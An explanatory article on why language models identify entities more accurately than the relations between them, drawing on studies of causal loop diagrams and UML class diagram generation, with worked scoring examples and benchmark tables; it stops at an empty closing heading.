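# Why language models find the entities in a text but get the relations between them wrong

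## What does it mean to find the entities but miss the relations?

Information extraction is the task of turning ordinary text into records that a computer can search, count or draw. Most of the work is finding the entities, which are the things, events or variables that a text mentions, and the relations, or connections, between them. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do both, and models that also take images can do the same with diagrams. They are usually much better at finding entities than relations.

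In the newest tests, models still identify items better than the connections between them. *Knossos and Ariadne* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked several models to list every item and connection in 1,200 computer-generated diagrams, such as food webs, circuits and route maps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 96.8 out of 100 on items and 81.1 on connections, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.4 and 70.4. The gap used to be wider. In *TopoAgent* (2026), an earlier test by the same group, the 2024 model GPT-4o scored 93.3 on the items in one set of diagrams and 32.8 on the arrows between them. Models show a similar gap on text. *LA-RL* (You, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini-2.5, with no training for the task, scored 73.3 on entities and 32.0 on relations in a collection of scientific papers.

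### Nodes, edges and lists

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. When researchers turn a text into a graph, each entity becomes a node and each relation becomes an edge. Edges often have a direction, from a source to a target, and many have a label for the kind of relation, such as "causes", "works for" or "is part of". In a causal diagram, the label is usually a polarity, which is plus if the two variables move in the same direction and minus if they move in opposite directions.

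Guo and colleagues write this as G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and each edge in E is an ordered pair (s, t), source first, with a type added if the diagram defines one. People who work on text tend to write triples instead. *LLMs Underperform Graph-Based Parsers on Supervised Relation Extraction for Complex Graphs* (Gajo, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) uses the form [head, relation, dependent], so "Lyon lies in the Rhône department" would become [Lyon, located in, Rhône].

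A language model predicts what comes next in a text, as a Stanford University chapter on building knowledge graphs explains. It takes in the source text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then writes the graph as a text list, one token at a time. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) have models write each arrow as an entry with a "source" and a "sink". A program can then assemble the entries into a graph.

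Writing a graph this way is a little awkward because it puts a set of relations, which has no order, into an ordered list. *GenIE* (2021), an earlier system of this type, imposed a fixed order on its training examples to reduce the mismatch. Writing a graph as a list is also slow. Gajo and colleagues point out that a language model needs thousands of passes to write a large graph, while a small purpose-built parser needs one.

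Researchers grade the list by comparing it with a human-made reference graph. Saklad and colleagues took theirs from 292 academic papers, each built around a causal loop diagram (a graph of variables whose arrows show what influences what). Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, made theirs for two hurricanes by starting from a general chart of storm impacts and keeping only the arrows that official post-storm reports support.

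### A worked example

Take this short text:

> Irrigation raises yields. Higher yields raise income, and income pays for more irrigation. Irrigation lowers the water table.

The reference graph has four nodes (irrigation, yields, income and the water table) and four edges. Suppose a model returns the same four nodes, and four edges of its own:

| Reference graph | Model's graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
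| irrigation → yields (+) | irrigation → yields (+) | right |
| yields → income (+) | income → yields (+) | reversed |
| income → irrigation (+) | income → irrigation (+) | right |
| irrigation → water table (−) | yields → water table (−) | wrong source |

Precision is the share of the proposed items that are right. Recall is the share of the true items that the model found. F1, the score in the figures above, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). It stays low if either is low.

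The model proposed four nodes and all four are right, so node precision is 4/4. The reference graph has only those four nodes, so recall is also 4/4 and node F1 is 1.0. Two of the four arrows the model proposed are right, so edge precision is 2/4. The reference graph has four arrows and the model found two of them, so edge recall is also 2/4. Edge F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

Calling the graph "half right" understates the damage. The passage mainly describes a loop in which irrigation raises yields, yields raise income, and income buys more irrigation. The model's graph has a complete and correct list of variables but loses the loop, because nothing leads back to income. Anyone who planned a farm policy from that graph would treat income as an outside cause.

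Precision and recall can differ. If the model had left out the water-table arrow, it would have proposed three edges with two right, for a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.57, which is slightly better than its F1 with the wrong arrow. Scores also depend on whether a study counts nodes and edges separately. Jeong and colleagues report precision and recall for each, but their F1 combines the two, and by their formula the model's irrigation graph would get 0.75.

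### The ways a relation can fail

The example contains two kinds of error, and there are three more. With the same text, they look like this:

- Missing: the model leaves out income → irrigation.
- Invented: the model adds irrigation → income, an arrow that the reference graph does not have.
- Reversed: the model writes income → yields for yields → income.
- Attached to the wrong entity: the model finds an arrow into the water table but starts it from yields.
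- Wrong label or polarity: the model joins irrigation to the water table in the right direction and marks the arrow plus.

A program that compares two lists of arrows can register only the first two kinds of error. It counts a reversed arrow, or an arrow with one wrong end, as both an invented edge and a missing one. Jeong and colleagues partly correct for this by also counting the edits needed to turn the model's graph into the reference graph (the structural Hamming distance), with a reversal counted as one edit. The irrigation graph needs three edits, one to flip an arrow, one to delete the false water-table arrow and one to add the true one. The fifth kind of error, a wrong sign, may not register at all, because an edge score that ignores labels gives the arrow full credit.

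Missing relations seem to be the most common failure in text. You and colleagues sorted 1,362 relation errors that the small model Qwen2.5-7B made on scientific papers, using categories much like those in *LC-ICL* (2026). Of these errors, 37% were missing relations, 31% were wrong entity or relation types, and 19% were wrong relations between the right two entities. Their scheme has no category for relations the model made up, so it doesn't show how common those are.

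Other work suggests that they are common, at least for causes. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested whether models can tell a direct causal link from the lack of one. In 68 of 72 pairings of a model with a dataset, recall was higher than precision, which is typical of a classifier that answers "yes" too readily. The paper attributes this to models often treating a causal relation between two things as evidence that one directly causes the other. The invented arrow from irrigation to income is an error of this kind, because irrigation raises income indirectly, through yields. People make the same error. *iTAG* (2026), in which eleven annotators marked causal links in short texts, lists it among the typical false arrows, although the median graph had less than one false arrow of any kind.

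Reversals are rare. They made up 9 of the 1,362 errors that You and colleagues counted, and between 0.5% and 1.1% of the arrows that ten models produced in a study by Saklad and colleagues. Guo and colleagues conclude that direction is no longer a major bottleneck for drawn diagrams. Some label errors also reverse the relation, however. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 errors, including one where the model wrote that one district contains another, while the reference listed the first as part of the second. The same model labelled the relation between Lyon and Rhône "country", which is simply a wrong label on the right pair.

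An arrow with one wrong end can be harder to spot, because both entities belong in the graph or sound as if they do. Saklad and colleagues describe a case from a paper on farming in China's Qinba Mountains. The reference graph has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and arable land to total grain output. DeepSeek R1's reasoning included precipitation, but its answer left out both rainfall and sunshine. The answer included arable land, but with an arrow to cash crops instead of total grain output.

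### Why an edge takes more than a node

A model gets an entity right by naming it correctly, but to get a relation right it must name two entities correctly, usually in the right order, and under stricter rules it must also give the relation the right label. Gajo and colleagues accept a triple only if both entities and the relation match.

So errors in the nodes cause errors in the edges. If the model had missed irrigation in the example, its node F1 would still be 0.86. But three of the four arrows start or end at irrigation, so the model could find only yields → income, and its edge F1 could be at most 0.4.

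That arithmetic explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it in the drawn diagrams. If GPT-5.6 had about a 97% chance of finding each node, and its misses were independent, it would find both ends of an edge about 94% of the time. Its F1 score for edges was 81. This is only a rough check, because F1 is not a probability and misses do cluster, but it suggests that a good part of the loss comes from connecting the nodes.

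There are also far more possible relations than entities. Four nodes allow 4 × 3 = 12 arrows, and the irrigation text supports four of them. The average reference graph in Saklad and colleagues' collection has 25 nodes and about 37 arrows, but 25 nodes allow 25 × 24 = 600. Most of those 600 are wrong, and quite a few of the wrong ones will be plausible.

The evidence for a relation may also be spread over several sentences, even when one sentence is enough to find the entity. If the last sentence of the example had been "The practice also lowers the water table", a model could still copy the node "water table" from that sentence alone, but it would need the earlier ones to work out which practice lowers it. *DocRED* (2019), a widely used set of Wikipedia passages, was designed to test such relations. *A Comprehensive Survey of Document-level Relation Extraction (2016-2023)* (2023) repeats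 an estimate that 40.7% of DocRED's relations require reasoning over more than one sentence. But *Three Sentences Are All You Need* (2021) found that more than 96% of the relations have at most three supporting sentences, in passages that average eight.

Identifying the right entities on each side of a relation also depends on binding, or keeping track of which entity goes with which attribute, partner or role. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), models do this partly by position, which becomes an unreliable signal for entities in the middle of a text.

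### A weakness, or a harder task?

A low edge score can therefore have two explanations. Models may have a particular weakness with relations, beyond their general trouble with reading. Or relations may be harder than entities for anyone to extract and score, partly because strict matching can count a defensible relation as an error.

One check is whether people find relations harder too. In *Multi-Task Identification of Entities, Relations, and Coreference for Scientific Knowledge Graph Construction* (2018), experts who marked up the same scientific abstracts reached a chance-corrected agreement of 76.9% on entities and 67.8% on relations. *SciER* (2024), the collection behind the Gemini-2.5 scores above, reports almost equal agreement on six papers that annotators marked from scratch, with 74.1% on entities and 73.8% on relations. Its larger gap, 94.2% against 70.8%, was measured when annotators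 started from ready-made entity labels. Six papers is a small sample, and agreement between people is not on the same scale as F1, but both from-scratch differences are far smaller than the drop from 73.3 to 32.0.

Diagrams allow a cleaner comparison because the arrows are printed on the page. When a second person copied 37 of the published diagrams for Saklad and colleagues, the two copies agreed with an F1 of 0.997 on nodes and 0.984 on edges, so edges were hardly harder than nodes for a careful person to copy. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 different diagrams, so the models' results are not exactly comparable with these.

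Another check is a given-nodes test, in which the model gets the correct entities and has to find only the relations. Jeong and colleagues came close to this. They gave the model a fixed list of variables and thousands of social media posts about a hurricane, and it had to pick out the relevant variables and connect them. For Hurricane Irma, GPT-5.5 picked out every variable in the reference graph but found only 45% of the arrows. Of the arrows it proposed, 64% were right. Even here, it is hard to tell whether the model is at fault, because the reference graph came from official reports, and the people posting during the storm may never have mentioned some of the links.

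## How well do models turn a text into a causal diagram?

Academic papers with causal loop diagrams are a fairer test than the hurricane posts, because the same people wrote the text and drew the diagram. These diagrams are used in system dynamics, the study of how things like epidemics, fisheries and housing markets change over time. The best models recover less than a third of the arrows in the published diagrams, but models of the same generation often make no mistakes on short texts that state every link explicitly.

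### How a causal loop diagram works

A plus on an arrow means the two variables move in the same direction, not that anything is growing. "More irrigation raises yields" and "less irrigation lowers yields" describe the same plus arrow. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) note in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* that this often confuses students, since a decrease that causes another decrease still gets a plus. Some modellers write S for "same" and O for "opposite" instead of plus and minus.

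The signs matter because the arrows form loops, and the number of minus signs in a loop determines how it behaves. If the number is even, including zero, the loop is reinforcing, which means that a change in any variable leads to further change in the same direction. The loop from irrigation to yields to income and back has no minus signs, so growth in any of the three leads to more growth.

If the number of minus arrows is odd, the loop is balancing, which means that a change in one variable leads to effects that counteract it. Suppose the irrigation text also said that farmers pump less when the water table falls. That adds a plus arrow from the water table to irrigation. With the minus arrow from irrigation to the water table, this forms a loop with one minus, in which heavy irrigation eventually limits itself. If a model got either sign wrong, the diagram would instead show heavy irrigation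 leading to even more irrigation.

Of the 292 published diagrams that Saklad and colleagues collected, 90% have at least one loop, and the median diagram has eight. On average, 64% of a diagram's variables lie on a loop, so a missing arrow can easily break one or more.

### Diagrams from academic papers

Saklad and colleagues built their collection by searching two open-access publishers, MDPI and PLOS, for papers that mention causal loop diagrams. They found 646 and kept those with a single legible diagram, or a series of diagrams leading up to one. The subjects range from engineering and environmental science to health. The average text is about 40,000 characters, or very roughly 6,000 words.

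To avoid giving away the answer, they also cut the figures and appendices, then had OpenAI's o3-mini delete passages that described the diagram directly, such as a table of its arrows. This left the paper's general discussion of its subject. Working from that text is closer to how someone would use such a tool in practice, though some of the deleted passages may have contained the only mention of a link.

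One text can support a correct diagram with five variables or with fifty, so the prompt fixed the number of nodes to match the authors' diagram. Each model chose its own variables.

Another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, judged the results. For precision, it credited each variable or arrow that matched the authors' diagram or had support in the text. For recall, it counted only the authors' diagram and gave more weight to the items it judged central. The combined F1 score pools variables and arrows.

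| Model | Node precision | Node recall | Edge precision | Edge recall | Combined F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.535 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.510 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.501 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.295 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the ten models, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest. Saklad and colleagues presented these scores at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, but the newest of the ten models date from late 2025, and later ones may do better. The scores also depend somewhat on which model judges the graphs. DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash largely agreed on which graphs were better, but their scores differed by about 0.12 on average.

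The high precision is a little misleading, because the papers support many more arrows than their diagrams show. About 88% of the arrows from Claude Opus 4.5 had some support in the text, but only 33% matched an arrow in the diagram. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 85% and 23%. Some of the unmatched arrows may be valid ones that the papers' authors chose to leave out. Saklad and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts only matches with the diagram and weights every item equally. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 has an F1 of 0.59 on variables and 0.30 on arrows.

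### Missing variables and missing arrows

The models also did badly on the variables. On the computer-generated diagrams in the previous section, the best models found nearly every item and lost points on the connections. Here, Claude Opus 4.5 missed about four in ten of the authors' variables by the strict count, even though it was given the number to find.

Saklad and colleagues estimate that the texts mention 88% of those variables, at least indirectly. But a long paper mentions far more things than its diagram contains, and whoever drew the diagram had to decide which ones to include, which to merge and what to call them. A model can copy a name from the page more easily than it can arrive at the broad variable an expert would choose.

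Experts do not always choose the same variables either. Saklad and colleagues gave an economist the paper on the Qinba Mountains, where DeepSeek R1 had left out rainfall and sunshine and connected arable land to the wrong crop. The economist included all three causes but drew their arrows to total household income. In the paper's diagram, they lead to total grain output, which in turn affects the county's GDP. Saklad and colleagues accept the economist's version as a valid simplification, and it captures the point better than R1's did. Still, a program that compared the two lists of arrows would mark all three as wrong. The passage they quote as the clearest evidence for these arrows describes land and climate as fundamental to agriculture but does not mention grain output. The test covered one expert and one part of one diagram, so it shows that a person can do the task, but not how well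 people do it in general.

To separate the two problems, Saklad and colleagues also ran a given-nodes test. Each model received the paper and a numbered list of all the variables in the diagram, and had to use each variable at least once. A program then compared the arrows exactly, without a judge. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.58 on precision and 0.54 on recall, with an edge F1 of 0.55.

Supplying the list of variables nearly doubled the score for arrows, from a strict edge score of 0.30 to 0.55. DeepSeek R1 went from 0.23 to 0.50, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.11 to 0.27. The comparison is rough, since a judge matched the arrows in one case and a program did in the other, but it suggests that missing variables cause a large share of the missing arrows, as one would expect when every arrow needs both of its ends. Saklad and colleagues conclude that identifying the variables is a small part of the difficulty,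 but they compare the 0.55 with the 0.535 in the table, which includes credit for variables as well as arrows. Variables are easier, so the strict edge score is a closer match.

Even when given every variable, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 46% of the arrows in the authors' diagrams, and 42% of the arrows it drew were not in them. This is still far better than chance, since an arrow placed at random in the median diagram would be right only 7% of the time. But the model may have got some arrows right with little help from the text, because a model that sees "annual precipitation" and "total grain output" in a list can guess the arrow between them without reading the paper.

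### Short texts about invented things

Schoenberg and colleagues made that kind of guessing impossible by using made-up nouns. Their program takes the nouns from a list of 56 and puts them into sentences of one form, such as "The more frimbulators there are, the fewer whatajigs there are." It generates the text and the reference graph together, so each text has exactly one correct diagram.

There are 24 of these translation tests. Four have a single sentence, fourteen describe one loop of two to seven variables, and six describe two, three or five overlapping loops. A model fails a test if it misses even one arrow, invents one or gets one sign wrong. The models answered through sd-ai, an open-source tool that connects language models to system dynamics software.

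In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4.5-preview passed all 24 tests. The eleven models in the study passed about half on average, and GPT-4o-mini passed just one. Most models were good at finding the arrows but often gave them the wrong sign. GPT-4o found every arrow in every text and invented none, yet it still failed 14 tests. In each failure, it had read a sentence of the form "the less X, the fewer Y" and marked the arrow minus. The arrow should be plus because X and Y change in the same direction, a notation that also confuses students.

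The other models had similar trouble. Of the 123 failed tests across all eleven models, 60 had only wrong signs, 17 had only invented arrows, 2 had only missing arrows, and 44 had more than one kind of error. Some of the invented arrows were naming errors. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite drew a plus arrow from "fewer frimbulators" to "fewer whatajigs". This makes sense, but the program rejected it because the variables should have been "frimbulators" and "whatajigs".

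Models may well make the same sign errors on real papers. Saklad and colleagues' test would not reveal them, because their copies of the published diagrams record where each arrow starts and ends but not its sign.

### Newer models on the same tests

By 2026 the signs were much less of a problem. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) ran eight commercial models on the 24 translation tests, and each passed between 21 and 24. Two open models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.5, each passed 23 while running on a single desktop computer.

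The translation tests are now part of a larger set of 53, which Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, describe on behalf of the group that maintains it at the University at Buffalo. The other 29 tests come in three groups:

- Updating (8 tests): the model receives a diagram of invented things and a description of some new links. It must add the new links, keep all the old ones and invent nothing.
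- Limits (18 tests): the model explains the American Revolution or road rage with a diagram that follows instructions, such as using three named variables, at most five variables or at least eight loops.
- Expert causes (3 tests): the model reads a short text about a real situation and must include every variable and link that experts consider essential. Extra links cost nothing.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 below are from Metcalf and Schoenberg, and the rest are from Leitch.

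| Model | Translation (of 24) | Updating (of 8) | Limits (of 18) | Expert causes (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 7 | 15 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 1 | 14 | 2 |

The models' scores vary most on updating an existing diagram. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors, while o4-mini, which is nearly perfect at drawing a new diagram, passed one test in eight. Leitch found that the open models failed by dropping old arrows and adding new ones to close loops that the text only hinted at. Limits of the computer they ran on also explain some of their low scores. Qwen 3.5 passed none of the updating tests because it ran out of time on all of them, and Kimi K2.5, which passed one, was set to take in less text than it normally can.

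Models make different errors on tests that set a minimum or maximum. In Schoenberg and colleagues' 2025 results, 40 of the 66 failures on these tests came from drawing too few loops, a serious fault because the diagram is meant to show them. Newer commercial models tend to draw too much instead. Leitch reports that they added extra links on 33% of the tests that set a maximum and failed 17% of those that set a minimum.

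Leitch also says that one translation test is difficult for every model. In that test, a cause works through an intermediate variable that the text never names. This description is hard to reconcile with the scores in the same paper, where three Gemini models passed all 24 tests, or with Metcalf and Schoenberg's account, in which a program writes simple sentences that describe the diagram.

The tests of expert causes most resemble the work on academic papers, and the models did worst on them. No model on Metcalf and Schoenberg's list passed more than one of the three, though three all-or-nothing tests are a very small sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all three, then passed two of three similar tests that asked for a simulation model instead of a diagram. When Metcalf and Schoenberg presented the results at a conference in July 2026, the list still had the same seven models as in May.

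### Wording, length or size?

The academic papers are much longer than the invented texts, usually have bigger diagrams, and seldom state each link in its own sentence. The last difference probably matters most.

Saklad and colleagues illustrate the difference between explicit and implicit causal text with an example about athletes. The explicit version states that practice improves performance and builds confidence, and that confidence also improves performance. In the implicit version, the athletes spent extra time at the training facility, coaches noticed better attitudes, and results exceeded expectations. Most readers would draw the same three arrows from both, even though the implicit version doesn't state any causal links.

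DeepSeek R1 labeled each variable in each paper's diagram as named in the text, implied by it or absent, to measure how explicit the text was. For all ten models, the combined F1 fell by about half between the papers that mention the most of their variables and those that mention the fewest. No model did well even on the most explicit papers. The labels cover only the variables, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from links that the text leaves unstated.

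The size of the diagram had much less effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.02 lower on the quarter of diagrams with the most arrows than on the quarter with the fewest, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.03 lower. The largest drop was 0.12, for the older Qwen 2.5 32B. Size also seems to matter little for the invented texts. The biggest of them describe five overlapping loops with up to 22 arrows, as many as in some published diagrams, and several models reproduce them without an error.

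Length is harder to rule out as a cause. For nine of the ten models, scores on the longest and shortest quarters of the papers differed by at most 0.03, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.08 higher on the longest. But longer papers also tend to mention more of their variables, which could hide a harmful effect of length, and most of the shorter papers are still far longer than a paragraph about frimbulators. The tests of expert causes are some evidence that length isn't the main cause, since the models failed most of them on short texts. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would describe the same diagram twice at the same length, once with every link stated and once as an ordinary paper would describe it.

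## How well do models turn requirements into software class diagrams?

Models can find most of the classes named in a set of requirements, but they often connect the right two classes with the wrong type of relationship. There are more ways to get a relationship in a software class diagram wrong than an arrow in a causal loop diagram, because the relationship needs two classes, one of several types and usually a number at each end, while the arrow needs only a source, a target and a sign.

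### How a class diagram works

A class is a kind of object that software keeps track of, such as a customer or an order. A class diagram shows each class as a box that lists its attributes (the data it holds, such as an address) and its methods (what it can do, such as cancel an order). Lines between the boxes show how the classes are related. Developers use the diagram as a plan for the code, so a mistake in it can end up in the finished program.

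Take these requirements for a small shop:

> A customer can place any number of orders. Each order belongs to one customer and consists of one or more lines, which are deleted with the order. Gold customers are customers who get a discount.

The diagram has four classes (customer, gold customer, order and order line) and three relationships:

| Classes | Type | What it means | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
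| Customer and order | Association | The two are linked, and neither is part of the other | One customer, any number of orders |
| Order and order line | Composition | The line is part of the order and cannot outlive it | One order, one or more lines |
| Gold customer and customer | Inheritance | A gold customer is a kind of customer, with the same attributes and methods | Does not apply |

The last column gives the multiplicity, or how many objects may take part at each end. Aggregation is a looser version of composition in which the part can outlive the whole, as players do when a team breaks up.

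Models usually write the diagram in PlantUML, a text notation that a program turns into a drawing. The composition above would be `Order "1" *-- "1..*" OrderLine`. Changing the asterisk before the dashes to the letter "o" makes it an aggregation, and deleting it makes it an association. With either change, the order lines no longer disappear with the order.

*Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling* (Seibert, 2026) assembles 53 human-made diagrams with 540 classes and 710 relationships. Half of the relationships are plain associations, 21% are compositions and 19% are inheritance. Multiplicities appear at 70% of the relationship ends. A model that found every relationship but drew each one as a plain association would get the type right only half the time.

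### Students with ChatGPT

*How LLMs Aid in UML Modeling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates diagrams of an order-processing system that 45 software engineering students at Wuhan University drew in 2023. All had help from a language model, which for 42 of them was ChatGPT. The attributes were correct in 91% of the class diagrams, the methods in 76% and the classes in 67%. Relationships were correct least often, at 28.57% according to the paper's text and 24.44% according to its table. The table is probably right, because 24.44% corresponds to 11 of 45 diagrams and fits the paper's reported average.

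These percentages aren't strictly comparable because the criteria differed. A diagram earned the point for classes only if it included all seven core classes, and the point for relationships only if it had three core relationships and no obvious errors. For the attributes point, the reviewers only had to find the attributes reasonable.

The study also scored students working with a model rather than a model alone. More than half of them reworked the model's output by hand. Across the three kinds of diagram in the assignment, these students averaged 8.2 points out of 11, compared with 6.9 for those who used the model's PlantUML diagrams directly.

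In a simpler kind of diagram, which shows who uses the system and for what, all 45 students connected the users to the right tasks, but only eight showed that a gold customer is a kind of customer.

### Where the errors enter

Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, looked for the point at which a model goes wrong. They used DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It drew diagrams for 20 teaching exercises, three times each, and annotators compared its reasoning with both the requirements and the final PlantUML code. They found errors in three places:

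- Between the requirements and the reasoning: the model adds something that the requirements do not support, or misses something that they call for. In an exercise about a movie shop, it added a supplier and a restocking order, although the text mentions neither.
- Within the reasoning: the model misuses the notation, gets distracted by the look of the diagram or wavers between unsupported alternatives. In one case it meant to draw a composition between an order and its lines but wrote the symbol for aggregation.
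- Between the reasoning and the diagram code: the code differs from what the model had planned. In an exercise about a factory, the plan let many order lines refer to the same product type, but the code allowed only one.

Rahmanian and colleagues then ran DeepSeek-R1 on 120 other descriptions and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to mark the errors and GPT-4o to check them. They also gave the original 20 exercises to a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and annotated those results by hand.

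| Where the error entered | DeepSeek-R1, 20 exercises | DeepSeek-R1, 120 descriptions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 20 exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements to reasoning | 30.9% | 37.0% | 56.7% |
| Within the reasoning | 20.9% | 21.3% | 37.5% |
| Reasoning to code | 48.2% | 41.7% | 5.8% |

Almost half of DeepSeek-R1's errors on the exercises arose when it turned its own plan into code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made only six errors of this kind in 20 diagrams, and all six were reversed multiplicities.

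The share grew partly because other errors became rarer, but these errors also became more frequent. The published figures imply about seven errors per diagram for DeepSeek-R1 and five for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Errors between reasoning and code fell from about 3.4 per diagram to 0.3, while errors between requirements and reasoning rose from about 2.2 to 3. The newer model was much better at turning its plans into code, but those plans contained more relations that the text does not support, about one per diagram compared with 0.4 for the older model.

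That comparison includes only 20 diagrams from the newer model. Some categories are also hard to apply. In the original set, two annotators working separately agreed closely on errors in the code (an F1 of 94%) but less well on errors within the reasoning (62%). A model's written reasoning also may not fully reflect how it reached its answer.

The length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had no clear effect on the number of errors. Longer and more varied requirements tended to produce fewer errors, especially in the step from the requirements to the reasoning. Rahmanian and colleagues suggest that longer requirements may spell out more, leaving the model less to guess. They did not test this, but it would fit the results on causal diagrams, where models did better on papers that named more of their variables.

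### A composition that the text does not support

In one of the exercises, a project uses requirements as input and produces a system, or part of one, as output. Both the input and the output are work products, which are "created, used, updated, and elaborated on throughout a project".

DeepSeek-R1 quoted this line almost word for word, inferred from it that the requirements and the system were work products of the project, and concluded that "composition is appropriate". It then drew one composition from the project to any number of requirements and another to exactly one system.

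The model had the right classes and connected the right pairs. The text supports an association in both cases, since a project uses requirements and produces a system. But a composition would mean that neither the requirements nor the system can outlive the project. The quoted line does not suggest this, and most systems are built to stay in use after the project ends. If a developer followed the diagram literally, deleting a finished project from the database would also delete the system it had produced.

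The model's diagram also includes multiplicities that the text doesn't state. Each system belongs to exactly one project, although the words "part of a system" suggest that several projects might contribute to the same system.

Rahmanian and colleagues repeatedly saw DeepSeek-R1 write something like "the problem says" in its reasoning, repeat a requirement, and then treat the quotation as evidence for a decision that the requirement did not support. They do not report how often this happened. They suggest using a program to find these quotations so that a person can check the decisions that follow.

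### Testing stricter instructions

Rahmanian and colleagues tested whether a better prompt would help three small open models. They gave the models 13 sets of requirements, each from a different field, such as banking, health care or logistics. The human-made diagram for each set has between 5 and 16 classes. The models were Qwen3-32B, with about 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion, and a version of Qwen3-8B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1.

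Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it received a minimal prompt. In the second, the prompt included rules based on the earlier errors. The model had to quote the requirements to justify each class, add multiplicities only where the text supported them, and use composition only where the part depends on the whole for its existence. In the third, the model also reviewed its finished code against its own reasoning. The scores are F1, out of 100:

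| Model | Element | Minimal prompt | With rules | With rules and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Classes | 89.7 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Relationships | 82.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Classes | 86.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Relationships | 70.4 | 73.9 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | Classes | 84.1 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | Relationships | 67.5 | 74.3 | 71.4 |

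Relationships scored lower than both classes and attributes in every condition. Their scores ranged from 67.5 to 86.2, while those for classes ranged from 84.1 to 90.9. With the minimal prompt, the gap between classes and relationships was about 16 points for the two smaller models and 8 for Qwen3-32B. Strict marking is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the scorers also checked the requirements to see whether departures from the human-made diagram were justified.

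The rules raised the relationship scores by 3.5 to 6.8 points. The review then lowered them for two models and raised them for one. One possible reason is that making the code match the reasoning doesn't help when the reasoning is wrong. With only 13 cases, the evidence for an improvement is fairly weak. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only three of the six overall scores with the new prompts were significantly better than those with the minimal prompt.

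Seibert tested two larger models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2, and found a smaller gap. On a set of 45 diagrams, GLM-5.1 scored 0.75 on classes and 0.68 on relationships with one prompt, and 0.69 and 0.70 with another. But the metric is known to overrate relationships. The second prompt included an instruction to use plain lines for everything except inheritance, although nearly a third of the relationships in the human-made diagrams are neither plain lines nor inheritance. The metric therefore probably gives some credit for relationships of the wrong type.

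### The right classes with the wrong relationship

Liang, Liang and Wang (2026) sorted relationship errors by type in *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs*. They compared diagrams by three older models (GPT-4 from 2023, o1-preview from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1) with expert diagrams of a parking lot, an online movie service and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

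The best model, o1-preview, included 44 of the 47 core classes (93.6%), which are those the requirements name. DeepSeek-R1 included 36 and GPT-4 28. The models did worse on implicit classes, which a designer has to work out from the business rules. DeepSeek-R1 found the most, with five of seven (71.4%). The experts also added ten classes for running the system, such as an administrator, and the models missed almost all of these. So models also have trouble finding entities that the text does not name.

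Liang and colleagues checked the relationships of the most connected classes in each diagram. Adding up their counts for all nine model diagrams gives 47 errors:

- 17 associations drawn as compositions or aggregations
- 16 compositions drawn as associations
- 4 compositions drawn as aggregations
- 7 missing associations
- 3 unnecessary associations

In 37 of the 47 errors, including all 16 by o1-preview, the model connected the right classes with the wrong type of relationship. The models turned associations into compositions about as often as the reverse, so they did not simply overuse one type.

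The count of relationship errors probably leaves out many relationships that belonged to missing classes. In the parking lot diagram, DeepSeek-R1 missed 11 core classes but made only two relationship errors. The count also excludes inheritance, on which the models differed widely. The experts' parking lot diagram has 18 classes in inheritance relationships, compared with 15 in o1-preview's, 5 in DeepSeek-R1's and none in GPT-4's.

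Other studies also report errors in relationships. *OODEval* (2026) sorts models' software design failures into 20 kinds, nine of which concern relationships. One of the nine is relying too heavily on a single type of relationship. *Unlocking UML Class Diagram Understanding in Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that wrong relationships remain fairly common in the output of *NOMAD* (2025), a system that divides the task among several agents.

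### Repairing the diagrams

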